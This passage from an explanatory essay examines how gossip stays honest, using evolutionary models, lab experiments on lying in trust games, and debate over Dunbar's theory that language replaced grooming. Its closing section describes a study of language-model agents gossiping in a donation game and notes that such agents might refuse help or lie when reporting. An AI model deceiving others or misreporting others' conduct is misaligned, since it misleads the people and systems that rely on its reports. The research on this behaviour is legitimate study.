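| 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
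| 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.16 |

The mark a person gets as an observer replaces the mark for their deeds, so rating people more on what they say means rating them less on what they do. When p is 0.5, refusing to help is already profitable, yet the loss from a false report is still well below 2. Instead of raising p, the camp would have to punish slander for longer. With p at 0.1, that would mean refusing the rival help for about ten rounds in a row.

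### Liars who know when nobody is watching

Odouard and Price acknowledge that their gossipers cannot change what they say based on whether someone is watching. They argue that this matters little because even a tiny chance of being caught deters a lie, but that is true only if the lie gains nothing.

Suppose a gossiper notices nine in ten of her observers and lies only when she sees none. The chance that someone is watching her anyway is then 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%, and her expected loss falls from 0.25 units to 0.03. Real people probably adjust in this way. *When and why does observability increase honesty* proposes that being observed makes people more honest to the extent that they care about their reputations, and that they care especially when they know others can pass on information about them.

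Gossipers can also choose their audience. For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (2021), Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues sent 309 people in the Netherlands four text messages a day for ten days, asking about gossip they had just sent or received. On an index from 0 to 100, participants valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with at 71 and their relationship with the target at 48. They valued the target about 21 points less when the gossip was about someone breaking a social rule than when it was not.

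In a study by the neuroscientist Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, people tended to gossip less with friends of the person they were talking about, especially if that person was popular (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2025). This protects the gossiper from retaliation, but it also keeps the story from the listeners most likely to know if it is false.

The model has other limits that its designers admit. It assumes an infinite population that plays forever. It also assumes that almost everyone already follows the norm, so the proof shows that honest gossip can last but not how it began. A camp in which 0 meant "good" and 1 meant "bad" would be just as stable. Human gossip also uses whole sentences instead of the single digit used in the model.

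The model's norm also has an odd consequence for people with an undeserved bad mark. If a woman gets a 0 by mistake and her next partner refuses to help her, she must give him a 1 for refusing a bad person, even though she knows she did nothing wrong. Odouard and Price argue that she would follow the norm because doing anything else would risk a loss, but they concede that this explanation may be too neat.

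### Comparing one story with another

A listener who can compare several accounts may not need observers. *Psychological Adaptations for Assessing Gossip Veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) reports four earlier experiments on what makes people believe gossip. Participants believed a story more when it had several sources and when those sources were independent. They believed it less when the gossiper was competing with the target or when they learned of an innocent explanation. Repetition alone made the story more believable only to people who found it relatively uninteresting.

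Independent sources deserve this extra trust. If three witnesses each give a false report 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But if three people repeat what the rival told them, the listener has only one report. Extra witnesses also help less when each is less reliable. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time.

In daily life, listeners may not pay much attention to the number of sources. Participants in Dores Cruz and colleagues' study were no more likely to believe gossip they had heard from more people. This may be because they believed nearly everything, so belief had little room to rise. They may also have had few chances to compare accounts, since about three-quarters of the gossip came from first-hand experience and about three-quarters of the exchanges involved only two people. If the forager and her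 accuser were alone at the grove, nobody else can give an independent account.

### Judging the speaker

In 2004, the biologists Mayuko Nakamaru and Masakado Kawata modelled the evolution of rumours that single out defectors who lie. A defector, someone who refuses to help, can benefit from a false rumour by accusing his victim before she accuses him.

One defence is to give less weight to reports from people with a bad name for refusing help. This works if people who refuse help also lie, and if they deserve their bad names. But if a man who refused help lies about it first and the camp believes him, the woman he refused gets the bad name, and people give less weight to her true account.

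It is also unclear whether people use this defence. The students in Sommerfeld's experiment seemed to ignore unfavourable remarks about a comment's author, and Live Science reports that those remarks included "nasty miser".

Another defence is to watch the target yourself. Odouard and Price cite a 2018 paper in which Robinson-Arnull argues that direct observation allows moral signals to evolve when people can also choose their partners. A man who has hunted with the forager can compare what he saw with what the rival says about her. If the two don't match, he can stop dealing with the rival for his own protection, so the camp doesn't need to organise a punishment. But people most need gossip about those they have never dealt with, and they can't check that gossip against their own experience.

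### A stake in the outcome

Gossipers may also be honest because a lie would hurt someone whose success matters to them. Biologists call the extent to which one individual's success depends on another's "fitness interdependence". In *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021) used it to model when a gossiper does better by being honest, and concluded that gossipers can follow a simple rule even when there is noise.

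A simplified version shows how this works. Let s_L be the gossiper's stake in the listener and s_T her stake in the target. A stake of 0.5 means that she gains half a unit whenever the other person gains one, and a negative stake means that she gains when the other person loses. Let Δ_L and Δ_T be how much better off the listener and the target are if she tells the truth than if she lies. She should be honest when

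s_L × Δ_L + s_T × Δ_T > 0.

Suppose the listener is choosing a hunting partner and will follow the gossiper's advice. If they hunt together and the partner is reliable, both men gain 2 units. If the partner is lazy, he gains 2 and the listener loses 2. Honest gossip therefore helps both men if the partner is reliable, but if he is lazy, it helps the listener at the partner's expense.

| The gossiper's position | s_L | s_T | About a reliable partner | About a lazy partner |
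|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the listener | 0.5 | 0 | honest | honest |
| Closer to the target than to the listener | 0.2 | 0.5 | honest | lies |
| Rival of the target | 0.2 | −0.5 | lies | honest |
| Rival of the listener | −0.5 | 0 | lies | lies |

This explains how gossip can be honest without any punishment. It also means that gossip is more credible when it goes against the gossiper's interests, as when someone praises a rival or criticizes a brother. Listeners can only use this cue if they know what the gossiper's interests are.

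*Nasty and Noble Notes* (2023) tested the effect of such stakes in a scenario study with 350 gossipers and a laboratory experiment with 126. The gossiper saw how one player, the target, treated another, the listener, in a prisoner's dilemma, and could send the listener a note before he responded. The experimenters tied the gossiper's earnings to the target's, to the listener's or to neither. According to the paper's subtitle, such interdependence drives self-serving gossip.

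### Why people bother to talk

Honest gossip also depends on people being willing to gossip. In Odouard and Price's model, observers penalize silence as much as a false report. But nobody in the model can take revenge on a gossiper, whereas a campmate who reports a theft may have to face the thief.

In 2024, Xinyue Pan and colleagues proposed that gossipers benefit because other people treat them better. Gossip spreads information about reputations, so more people begin to act on reputations. People then benefit from cooperating with known gossipers, who will tell others about it. This better treatment helps gossipers become more common, which makes reputations matter more.

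This may also give gossipers some reason to be honest. If a gossiper spoke badly of everyone, nobody would gain by treating her well, so she benefits if her reports depend on how people behave towards her. But she has much less reason to be truthful about how they treat anyone else.

### How often gossipers lie

In *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, Peters and Fonseca (2020) measured how often people lie when they gossip. They had 320 people play 20 rounds of a trust game in groups of 16. Half were investors, who could send a recipient up to 10 tokens a round. As in Jordan and colleagues' game, the experimenters tripled the amount and the recipient could return some of it. The investor then sent the recipient's next investor a message stating how many tokens had gone each way. The true figures stayed on the screen, so any false message was presumably deliberate.

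Each investor belonged to a red or a blue team. In half the groups, each investor on the higher-earning team received a bonus of five Australian dollars, so investors had a reason to mislead the other team. In the other half, team colour did not affect earnings.

| Share of messages that were false | To the investor's own team | To the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Teams did not compete | 21% | 19% |
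| Teams competed | 20% | 43% |

Overall, 828 of the 3,200 messages (about 26%) were false. Competition roughly doubled lying, but only to rivals, as the idea of a stake in the listener predicts. That idea doesn't explain why investors who gained nothing by lying still lied in one message out of five.

Part of the answer is that many of the lies exaggerated the truth instead of reversing it. Peters and Fonseca counted recipients as trustworthy if they returned at least a third of what they received. An exaggeration made a trustworthy recipient sound even better or an untrustworthy one sound even worse. A misrepresentation made a trustworthy recipient sound worse or an untrustworthy one sound better.

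Investors said afterwards that they misrepresented recipients to harm the listener, and exaggerated to help the listener or to make sure that recipients got what they deserved. When the teams weren't competing, the next investor's trust depended more strongly on the recipient's past conduct after an exaggeration than after the truth. After a misrepresentation, the relationship was slightly reversed, but the reversal wasn't statistically significant.

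Despite the lying to rivals, recipients returned about as much when the teams competed (34%) as when they didn't (37%), and investors trusted them about equally in both cases. Peters and Fonseca conclude that false gossip falls far short of destroying cooperation.

The incentives did get weaker, however. Investors who sent anything sent about 7 tokens on average, which tripled to about 21, so a recipient who returned half gave up about 10.5. With no competition, a message saying that he had returned half brought him about 5.2 more tokens from the next investor than a message saying he had returned nothing, or 15.5 after tripling. When the message came from a rival, the difference was only 1.7 tokens, or 5.1 after tripling, which was less than he gave up by returning half.

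Recipients probably didn't notice this. The experimenters hadn't told them that the teams were competing, and recipients expected messages to influence investors about as much in both versions of the game. In other experiments that Peters and Fonseca cite, people quickly took advantage once they learned that gossip had little influence. Peters and Fonseca's result therefore shows that lying did little damage over 20 rounds among people who didn't know about it. It is weaker evidence that cooperation would survive once they found out.

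Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know whether gossip is true. Dores Cruz and colleagues collected 5,284 reports of gossip. Participants judged 63% of the gossip they received to be definitely true, and their average rating was 6.37 out of 7. They were slightly less inclined to believe gossip when they thought the gossiper's interests conflicted with the target's or with their own. These figures measure belief, not accuracy, so they could mean that most gossip is true or that people are easily fooled.

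### Trusting the bearer of bad news

False gossip is penalized only if listeners detect it and then treat the gossiper worse. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, Fonseca and Peters (2021) tested both steps with 160 students, who played 24 rounds of a similar trust game. Each recipient followed a fixed strategy that the researchers had collected beforehand. The students competed for bonuses, and 36% of their messages were false.

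Each student rated how likely a message was to be accurate, then dealt with the recipient and rated the message again. Before the encounter, students often misjudged messages and found false criticism of trustworthy recipients more believable than the truth. Afterwards they did much better. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated false praise of untrustworthy recipients 34 points lower than true reports about them, and both kinds of lies about trustworthy recipients about 22 points lower than the truth.

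Fonseca and Peters counted ratings above 50 as belief and ratings below 50 as disbelief, and found that students judged 62% of messages correctly. A student who believed every message would have been right about as often, because about 64% of the messages were true.

Observers in Odouard and Price's model are right far more than 62% of the time. If they were right only 62% of the time, for both true and false reports, a liar would get a bad mark with probability 0.62 and an honest person with probability 0.38. The expected loss from a false report would then fall from 0.25 units to about 0.06.

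False criticism can also be harder to expose than false praise. A man who hears that the forager is honest goes to the grove and finds out whether it is full, but if he hears that she is a liar, he stays at home and doesn't find out whether she told the truth.

After the last round, each student decided how many of 10 tokens to entrust to the person who had sent the latest message.

| What the gossiper had done | Recipient was trustworthy | Recipient was untrustworthy |
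|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Made the recipient sound better | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Made the recipient sound worse | 3.5 | 5.0 |

When the recipient was trustworthy, students trusted honest gossipers more than those who had slandered him. But they gave the least trust to people who had truthfully reported that a recipient was untrustworthy. Even people who had falsely praised such a recipient received more trust, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Two of the other figures are very unreliable, because only three gossipers had overpraised a trustworthy recipient and only five had exaggerated an untrustworthy one's faults.

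Students sent more to gossipers they believed. Those certain that a message was true sent about 2 tokens more than those certain that it was false. But students also sent more to gossipers who had brought good news, whether or not it was true.

In a separate study, in which 82 adults made only hypothetical choices, lies fared worse. Participants entrusted 2.2 fewer tokens to gossipers who had slandered a trustworthy recipient than to those who had told the truth about him, and 1.5 fewer to those who had falsely praised an untrustworthy one. But they again entrusted about 1 token less to gossipers who gave honest bad news than to those who gave honest good news.

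This is a problem for any camp that relies on gossip to punish liars, because "she lied to me" is bad news. If saying so makes people trust the speaker less, victims have a reason to keep quiet or say something kinder. Listeners may suspect a bad motive, and *Punishing or praising gossipers* (Testori and colleagues, 2023) examines how people interpret the motives behind negative gossip. People still pass on bad news. In the Dutch study, 36% of the gossip was negative, 33% was positive and the rest was neutral, and about 15% of it concerned someone breaking a social rule.

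### How much false gossip is too much

Odouard and Price's model gives an upper limit on errors. Helping remains worthwhile only if

ε′ < ½ − γ[1 − p(1 − p)k] / [2β(1 − p)²k].

With p = 0.1, k = 0.95 and γ = 1, the limit depends on the value of help as follows.

| Value of receiving help (β) | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 38% |

If people always act as they intend and the only errors are in their reports, ε′ is the share of reports that are wrong. When β is 3, the 26% rate of false messages in Peters and Fonseca's experiment would then be tolerable, but the rates of 36% in the later experiment and 43% between rivals would be too high.

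This comparison probably makes gossip look worse than it is. Exaggerations count as lies in the experiments, but only lies that reverse a reputation, such as by turning a good name into a bad one, count towards the limit.

On the other hand, the limit is lower if news travels badly. In Nowak and Sigmund's simpler model, a potential helper has heard about a person with probability q. If a share x of what people hear is the reverse of the truth, a refuser loses help with probability q(1 − x), and an honest helper loses it with probability qx. Helping is worthwhile when

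q(1 − 2x)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the camp can tolerate reversals in up to 33% of reports if everyone hears the news (q = 1). The limit falls to 25% if q is 0.67, as in the camp of ten where two witnesses each told two people, and to 17% if q is 0.5.

These limits also assume that errors are spread randomly across people, whereas slander is aimed at someone in particular. If 5% of the camp's gossip is false, cooperation in general is not in danger. But if all of that 5% is about the forager, she can lose her reputation and her berry patch even though people in the camp nearly always tell the truth.

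## Whether language began as gossip

The forager's rival can slander her because the camp already has a language. Some theorists think language began as a way to talk about absent people. In the best-known version, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that talk replaced grooming, in which monkeys and apes maintain friendships by picking through each other's fur. If Dunbar is right, people have gossiped for as long as they have spoken. But the first gossips would have needed listeners to believe them when nobody yet had a reputation for honesty to lose.

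### From grooming to talk

The argument of Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, runs like this:

1. Grooming holds the groups of monkeys and apes together.
2. The larger the group, the more of the day its members spend grooming.
3. Human groups grew so large that grooming would have taken more time than anyone had.
4. Talk does the same work faster, because a speaker can address several people at once and keep her hands free for other things.
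5. Talk also carries news about absent people, so listeners can learn how others behave without having to watch them.

Dunbar later suggested that a key function of gossip, besides keeping up relationships, may be to control free riders, who enjoy the benefits of group life without contributing.

He estimated the size of human groups from the size of human brains. For 36 genera of primates, he compared the average group size, N, with the neocortex ratio, CR. This is the volume of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The best-fitting line was

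log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log CR.

The human neocortex takes up about 1,007 of the brain's 1,252 cubic centimetres, so its ratio to the rest of the brain is 4.1 and the predicted group has 147.8 members. This is "Dunbar's number", which people usually round to 150. Its 95% confidence limits are 100 and 231.

Dunbar then looked for human groups of that size. Among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, he found overnight camps averaging 38 people, tribes averaging 1,155, and villages or clans in between. In the nine societies with accurate counts, these villages and clans averaged 148. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Dunbar asked only whether some level of grouping had the predicted size, so he had several chances to find a match in each society.

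The figure for grooming time comes from 22 species of monkeys and apes that live in stable groups. If G is the percentage of the day that they spend grooming, the line is

G = −0.772 + 0.287N.

By Dunbar's equation, a group of 147.8 people would have to groom for 42% of the day. The highest figure he found for any species was 18.9%, in a group of baboons. He put the limit at about 20%, which by the same equation is enough for a group of about 72.

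To work out how much faster talk would have to be, Dunbar divided 147.8 by 53.5, the average size of a chimpanzee community. The result suggests that a speaker should be able to hold the attention of about 2.8 listeners, compared with a groomer's single partner. In a university refectory, Dunbar and a colleague counted about 2.4 listeners per speaker, and larger parties tended to split into separate conversations at multiples of about four people. If each listener counts as one grooming partner, 2.4 listeners reduce the 42% to about 17%, which is within the limit. However, conversations may be small for a simpler reason, which is that voices fade with distance. In the noise of an office or a street, people in a circle of more than about five can't hear each other without raising their voices.

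The last figure is the share of conversation on social topics, which was about 62% in a refectory sample (38% on personal relationships and 24% on personal experiences). Dunbar later put the share at about two thirds. Much of this isn't gossip, if gossip means evaluating someone who is absent, because it includes people talking about themselves and their relationships with those at the table.

### Bonding and policing

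In Dunbar's account, gossip has two functions. The first is bonding, in which people grow closer by spending time talking. What they talk about hardly matters, and Dunbar notes that much conversation is trivial or formulaic. The second is policing, in which people learn who has behaved badly and can then avoid or punish them. The content matters much more for policing, because a false report can lead people to punish the wrong person.

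A speaker can therefore deceive people about his loyalty or about the facts. A man who chats pleasantly with the forager may not intend to help her when she needs him, even if everything he says is true. A rival may falsely tell the camp that she lies about fruit, yet be a loyal friend to everyone he tells.

Communities that limit their own size provide some evidence that gossip can police behaviour. The Hutterites, a Christian group who farm communally in North America, split a community when it reaches about 150 people. They say that peer pressure alone can't control people's behaviour in a larger community, and that they would rather divide than create a police force. This fits the idea that informal talk works best in groups of about that size. But the Hutterites already have a language, a religion and strict rules, so we can learn little from them about how language began.

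Rivals can also use gossip against each other. Hess and Hagen (2002), in *Informational Warfare*, suggest that cliques may have made their members better at manipulating reputations this way. Several members of a clique could vouch for the same false story while seeming to be independent witnesses.

### Did human groups outgrow grooming?

The predicted group size is not robust. The human neocortex ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend his line well beyond the data, as he acknowledges. His equation also raises the ratio to a power of more than 3, so a human ratio 10% lower would reduce the prediction from 148 to about 103.

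Marc Hauser, who studied the macaques' food calls, and three colleagues also challenged the data. Their commentary appeared alongside Harcourt's reply to Dunbar, *Brains, grouping and language*. They argued that Dunbar had underestimated the social networks of prosimians, the branch of the primates that includes lemurs and bushbabies. When they counted prosimians that sleep together instead of those that forage together, the predicted human group shrank to 71.5 or 58, depending on whether they used logarithms. The result of Dunbar's grooming equation therefore depends heavily on which prosimian groups are counted.

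| Predicted human group | Members | Share of the day spent grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar's upper limit | 231 | 66% |
| Dunbar's estimate | 148 | 42% |
| Dunbar's lower limit | 100 | 28% |
| Prosimian sleeping groups, with logarithms | 71.5 | 20% |
| Prosimian sleeping groups, without logarithms | 58 | 16% |

If either of the last two estimates is right, people could have managed by grooming about as much as the most sociable baboons do, and would not have needed a faster method. In 2021, Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues again disputed the predicted group size.

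Harcourt doubted that brains limit group size at all. Fruit-eating primates have larger brains and live in larger groups than leaf-eaters, so diet could explain why brain size and group size are correlated. He also cited an experiment in which a researcher threw peanuts between pairs of macaques. In groups of fewer than 300, each animal seemed to know whether it was worth trying to beat the other to the nut. Macaques could apparently keep track of far more companions than Dunbar's equation allows for any monkey, although knowing who would win a peanut is fairly simple.

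Dunbar can reply that villages and clans of about 150 people exist, whatever the right equation for brains is. But the members of some of these clans live scattered and gather only once a year, for rituals. The grooming equation may not apply to them, because Dunbar fitted it to species in stable groups and left out those that, like chimpanzees, repeatedly split up and regroup. Hauser and colleagues point out that many researchers put humans in the same category as chimpanzees.

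Even if time for grooming did run short, talking to more people may not have been the solution. Dunbar thinks that monkeys in large groups groom more because they need stronger alliances with a few friends, who protect them from harassment by the rest of the group. Conversation seems to create weaker ties with more people. Dunbar answers that species with larger groups also have larger circles of close allies, but this makes the case for talk weaker than his total of 42% suggests.

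### Is talk too cheap to replace grooming?

Camilla Power and Chris Knight have raised a different objection, that sounds take too little effort to show the commitment that hours of grooming show. Hauser and colleagues made the same point in 1993. An animal that grooms a companion for an hour gives up an hour of feeding or rest, so it probably intends the friendship to last. Talking takes less time and effort, so listeners will find it harder to recognise someone who means to cheat them.

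Suppose a true friend gains 20 units from an alliance over many years, while a false friend gains only 5, because he accepts help in one fight and then deserts. If winning someone's trust takes grooming time worth 8 units, true friends will groom and false friends won't. But if talking for the same time wins the trust of three people, the false friend gives up only 2.7 units for each partner and gains 5, so he will talk too.

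To deter him, the conversation would have to take more than 15 units of time, compared with 5 for grooming a single partner. It would take three times as long to win three times as many friends, so talking would save no time. When time spent is the proof of commitment, talking to several people at once gives each of them weaker proof.

The objection is strong against talk as a replacement for grooming, but weaker against talk among animals that already know each other. Female baboons that meet every day can mostly rely on each other's soft grunts. A companion's record of help in past fights can show her commitment, and a friendly sound can then remind the listener that nothing has changed. Dunbar also accepts that people turn to touch rather than words when they want a very close relationship.

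Harcourt adds that favours build friendships only if an animal can limit them to those who return them. A groomer chooses one partner, but everyone within earshot can hear a call. Names, eye contact and a lowered voice help human speakers choose their listeners, but the first speakers had no names.

Today's conversations also don't show what language evolved for. Hauser and colleagues point out that a trait's present function need not be its original one. People who had acquired language for any reason would probably use it to talk about each other, because other people matter so much to their lives. Conversation also varies with the setting, and a meal in a refectory is an occasion for sociable talk. Among !Kung San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, researchers found mostly factual talk by day and mostly stories and jokes around the fire at night.

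### Reputation needs talk, and talk needs reputation

Using gossip to explain honest speech is circular, because gossip is also speech and must itself be kept honest. Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of language, argued in his 2014 book *Speaking Our Minds* that people mostly tell the truth because deception would damage their reputations. In a 2008 paper, he had argued that this process would reinforce itself once it started. People would gossip about who was reliable, and the same mechanisms would keep the gossip honest.

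The International Cognition and Culture Institute (ICCI) held an online discussion of the book in 2015. Its organiser, Olivier Morin, objected in ICCI's *No communication without reputation, no reputation without communication* that public reputation stays reliable only "by the very acts of communication that it is supposed to police". If reputation depends on honest reports, and honest reports depend on reporters' fear of a bad reputation, neither reputation nor honest reporting can come first.

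Morin considered whether people could have managed without reports from others, by remembering their own experiences and watching other people's. Certain fish that cooperate in cleaning off dead skin and parasites seem to do this, since they remember good partners and choose them again. But other fish can see when one stops cleaning too early, while listeners often can't check what they are told, because useful talk is mostly about things that are far away or in the past.

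In his example, someone says that a distant tree is full of juicy apples, and the listener finds the poisonous fruit of the manchineel. Before he can call the speaker a liar, he has to know that she wasn't simply mistaken and that he can tell the two trees apart himself. Even then, nobody else saw the lie. Morin concluded that Scott-Phillips had four things to explain:

- how people came to have regular dealings from which both sides gained;
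- how they told liars from speakers who were merely ignorant;
- how they knew that a speaker was better informed than they were;
- how news of a lie spread when few people could overhear it and nobody could yet report it.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thought some of this too demanding. A listener who has followed bad advice can trust the speaker less without deciding whether the advice was malicious. Mercier suspected that most bad information comes from carelessness, which a loss of trust can correct. Morin agreed that telling liars from ignorant speakers was not the worst of the four problems, but noted that no penalty can make an ignorant person well informed. Ignoring her for good may also be a mistake, because she may know something important next time.

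In his closing remarks in ICCI's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* (2015), Scott-Phillips replied that he had not explained how reputation could come to stabilise communication in the first place and had no good answers yet. He suggested that someone model how this could happen.

### Starting with lies that people can see for themselves

Mercier also pointed out that people often speak where others can overhear them. This could break the circle if enough people learn of a lie firsthand.

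Suppose the forager gains 2 units by lying, and everyone who knows about the lie will refuse to help her. Over the following days she will need help twice, each time from a random member of the group, and the help is worth 3 units each time. Her expected loss is 6 units multiplied by the share of people who know, so she does better by being honest if more than a third of the others know.

| Size of group | People who must know at first hand |
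|---|---|
| Camp of 10 | 4 |
| Average overnight camp of 38 | 13 |
| Clan of 150 | 50 |

In a small camp, people could quite possibly catch lies without gossip. If a woman announces across the fire that a grove is full of fruit, a dozen people may hear her and later see a man come back from it with an empty basket. They still have to rule out that birds ate the fruit, but nobody has to tell them what she said. In a clan of 150, however, few lies would have 50 witnesses. Direct observation may therefore have been enough to make the first speech honest, provided people spoke in public, in small groups, about things that others soon found out.

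Gossip could then have extended this protection gradually. Suppose only two of her nine campmates know about the lie at first hand, while each of the other seven has an even chance of hearing gossip about her. Let x be the share of gossip that is the reverse of the truth. Some people will then shun her even if she was honest, so what matters is how many more of them shun her if she lied. That share is

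2/9 + 7/9 × ½ × (1 − 2x),

and her extra loss from lying is 6 times as large.

| Share of gossip that is false | Extra loss from lying | Better choice for the forager |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.67 | tell the truth |
| 20% | 2.73 | tell the truth |
| 40% | 1.80 | lie |
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 1.33 | lie |

The tipping point is about 36%. If gossipers face the same penalty as other liars, gossip below this level tends to become more honest, which makes lying less attractive. Above it, lying is advantageous, gossip becomes less honest, and people go back to ignoring it. Small gains in reputation and honesty can reinforce each other, much as Scott-Phillips supposed, but only after something has pushed the camp below the tipping point.

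Witnesses can give a speaker a reason to be honest before gossip is useful. If four of the nine know about her lie first-hand, her extra loss is at least 2.67 units even when the gossip is pure guesswork. Gossip can improve once she has that reason to be honest.

This example shows that language could have begun as gossip, but not that it probably did. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that people already help each other and understand the words. Most formal models, including Odouard and Price's, start with a camp in which honesty is already common, so they leave out the difficult stage in which it becomes common.

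### Laughter and song before words

Dunbar has since put other steps between grooming and language. In *Group Size, Vocal Grooming and the Origins of Language*, he proposes that laughter came first, among early humans whose groups had begun to outgrow those of apes. Laughter and grooming both release endorphins, the body's own painkillers, which Dunbar thinks create the feeling of closeness. Only the animal being groomed seems to get this effect, whereas everyone who laughs gets it. People naturally laugh in groups of about three, so he estimates that laughter is three times as efficient as grooming.

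In this account, wordless singing followed around 500,000 years ago, when changes in anatomy suggest humans had gained finer control of their breathing. Singing appears to bond groups of any size. From about 400,000 years ago, regular fires added perhaps four or five hours of social time to the day. Words came last, and people used them mainly to tell stories.

These stages make the bonding role more plausible. Laughter is largely involuntary, so people who dislike their companions will find it harder to fake than a friendly remark. Singing together also takes time, which shows commitment, but a singer can address as many people at once as a speaker can, so the time shows less commitment to each of them.

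Laughter and song do little to police lying. A song without words makes no claim, so nobody can lie in it. Dunbar describes the next stage as "the very short additional step of mapping meaning onto sound". The step may have been short for people who could already control their breath, but it also made it possible to deceive with words, and laughter and song had given listeners no way to check a claim.

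The emphasis on stories also makes gossip less central to the account. An audience can enjoy a story and feel closer even if none of it happened, so storytelling could have flourished without honest speakers. And if singing had already bonded large groups, people no longer needed words to save time. Dunbar replies that only a few people fit around a fire, and that stories and jokes gave them a shared culture and more reasons to laugh. That may well be true, but it would make gossip about free riders a later use of language.

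### Simulated groomers and gossips

Slingerland, Mulder and colleagues, in *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Gossip and the Evolution of Language*, tested part of Dunbar's argument with a computer simulation. Each simulated individual inherited a single trait, its probability of gossiping instead of grooming. It lived for 30 rounds and remembered every social event it took part in, observed or heard about.

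Grooming involved two individuals and added 5 points to the bonds of each. Gossip involved two to four individuals and added 4 points divided by the number of partners. One member of the conversation also passed on 10 memories to the others. Four bystanders observed each event. An individual's success was its total bond points multiplied by the square of the number of events it remembered. The most successful 5% had two offspring, the least successful 5% had none, and the rest had one.

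When every individual started out only grooming, gossip evolved more readily in larger groups. The average probability of gossiping levelled off at about 0.7 in groups of more than 150. In a group of 10, at least six members already know about any event, so there is little news to pass on, whereas six people make up fewer than 4% of the members in a group of 160. Gossiping populations also knew about a larger share of events than populations that could only groom, although that share still fell as groups grew.

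These results support the idea that news becomes more valuable in larger groups, but not the idea that talk bonds people faster. In the simulation, an individual that talked with three partners gained only 1.33 points for its bonds, compared with 5 for grooming. An individual that only talked would have to remember nearly twice as many events as a groomer to do equally well.

The result also depends on how much individuals can see for themselves. Gossip became less common when Slingerland and colleagues increased the number of bystanders. They had no field data to support using four. This complicates the idea that honest speech started through direct observation, because the witnesses who make early speech honest also reduce the need for gossip.

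More importantly, no individual in the simulation could lie. Every memory was true, and listeners added the memories they heard to their own without question. Individuals could also gossip from the start, so the simulation shows when truthful individuals who can already gossip would choose to do so.

### Words for working together

According to a rival view, people first needed language to coordinate joint work. Dunbar presented his 1993 theory as an alternative to the older idea that language arose to help people plan hunts, but he later helped develop a model of coordination.

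David-Barrett and Dunbar (2016), in *Language as a coordination tool evolves slowly*, simulated groups whose members had to agree on a compass direction, which stands for any joint decision. Each of ten individuals started with a random direction and had links to four others. When two of them met, each moved halfway towards the direction it thought the other had given. It misheard by some number of degrees, ε, and a smaller ε stood for better language. After about 40 meetings each, individual i received

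h = −D − αd − β(180 − ε),

where D is the average distance between members' directions, d is i's own average distance from the others, α is the penalty for being out of step, and β is what it takes to hear more precisely.

If precision took too much effort relative to the penalty for failing to coordinate, members left the effort to others, and communication quickly collapsed. If it took little enough effort, precision improved in every generation, though slowly, because nobody gained much by hearing far better than their companions. Greater precision also allowed larger groups to coordinate.

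In this model, nobody has to punish an individual who makes no effort to understand, because it already suffers by ending up facing the wrong way. The same reasoning could apply to deception whenever the speaker needs the listener to get things right, as the forager does when she wants help carrying fruit.

David-Barrett and Dunbar did not test this, because the individuals in their model pass on directions without any strategy, and none prefers one direction to another. Real hunters may disagree about where to go, and one may exaggerate the tracks he saw so that the party passes his favourite waterhole. David-Barrett and Dunbar also note that language allows people to lie about what others have told them, which is harder to detect than a lie about something the speaker claims to have seen. Gossip about absent people gives far more opportunity for such lies than a shared hunt.

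The first words therefore seem more likely to have come from joint work than from gossip. In joint work, speakers and listeners often want the same thing, they find out within hours whether a message was right, and several people are usually there to see it. Once words had gained reliable meanings this way, people could have used them to talk about others, including those who were not there to answer.

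## What happens when AI agents gossip about each other

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of human text. Unlike the first speakers, they start with a working language and many examples of people praising and blaming each other. Researchers can also give each model a fixed name, a complete public record and an instruction to pursue only its own returns. Gossip should be able to discipline speakers under these conditions if it can do so at all.

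### How ALIGN works

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, built a system called ALIGN to test what happens when AI agents gossip about each other. The agents are copies of a language model that choose actions as well as write text. They mostly play the donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5.

Each encounter has three roles. The actor decides whether to help the recipient, who in this game is also the witness and sees what the actor did. The witness then writes a public message of up to 150 words in one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism). Everyone else is the audience, which can read the message but doesn't see the encounter. A public log keeps every message, and agents read it before deciding whether to help their next partner.

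Nine agents play 36 rounds, one for each possible pair. Each agent alternates between giving and receiving, so it decides whether to help only four times. Partners never meet again, so a favour can be returned only by a different agent.

### When helping should pay

Zhu and colleagues first work out what selfish agents should do. If everyone knows which round is last, no agent should ever help, even if everyone sees everything. The reasoning works backward from the last round, as it did for Sobel's enemy with a known last day. If the game has no known end but only the recipient sees a refusal, agents should still never help, because the recipient won't meet the donor again.

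Public gossip changes this if the game has no known end. Let c and b again be the cost and benefit of help, and γ the discount factor (δ earlier). An agent that keeps helping, and receives help in return, can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

If everyone shuns an agent that refuses to help, it gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. Helping is worth 2 units overall when γ is 0.5 and loses the agent about half a unit when γ is 0.1.

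The strategy in the published proof penalises justified refusals, a flaw it shares with image scoring. A norm that excuses these refusals and lets offenders regain a good reputation, as some of the leading eight do, would repair the proof without changing the threshold.

Two weaknesses remain. Everyone refusing to help is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by helping if the others ignore the gossip or lie when they gossip. As in Odouard and Price's first model, witnesses also have no positive reason to tell the truth.

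### Cooperation with and without gossip

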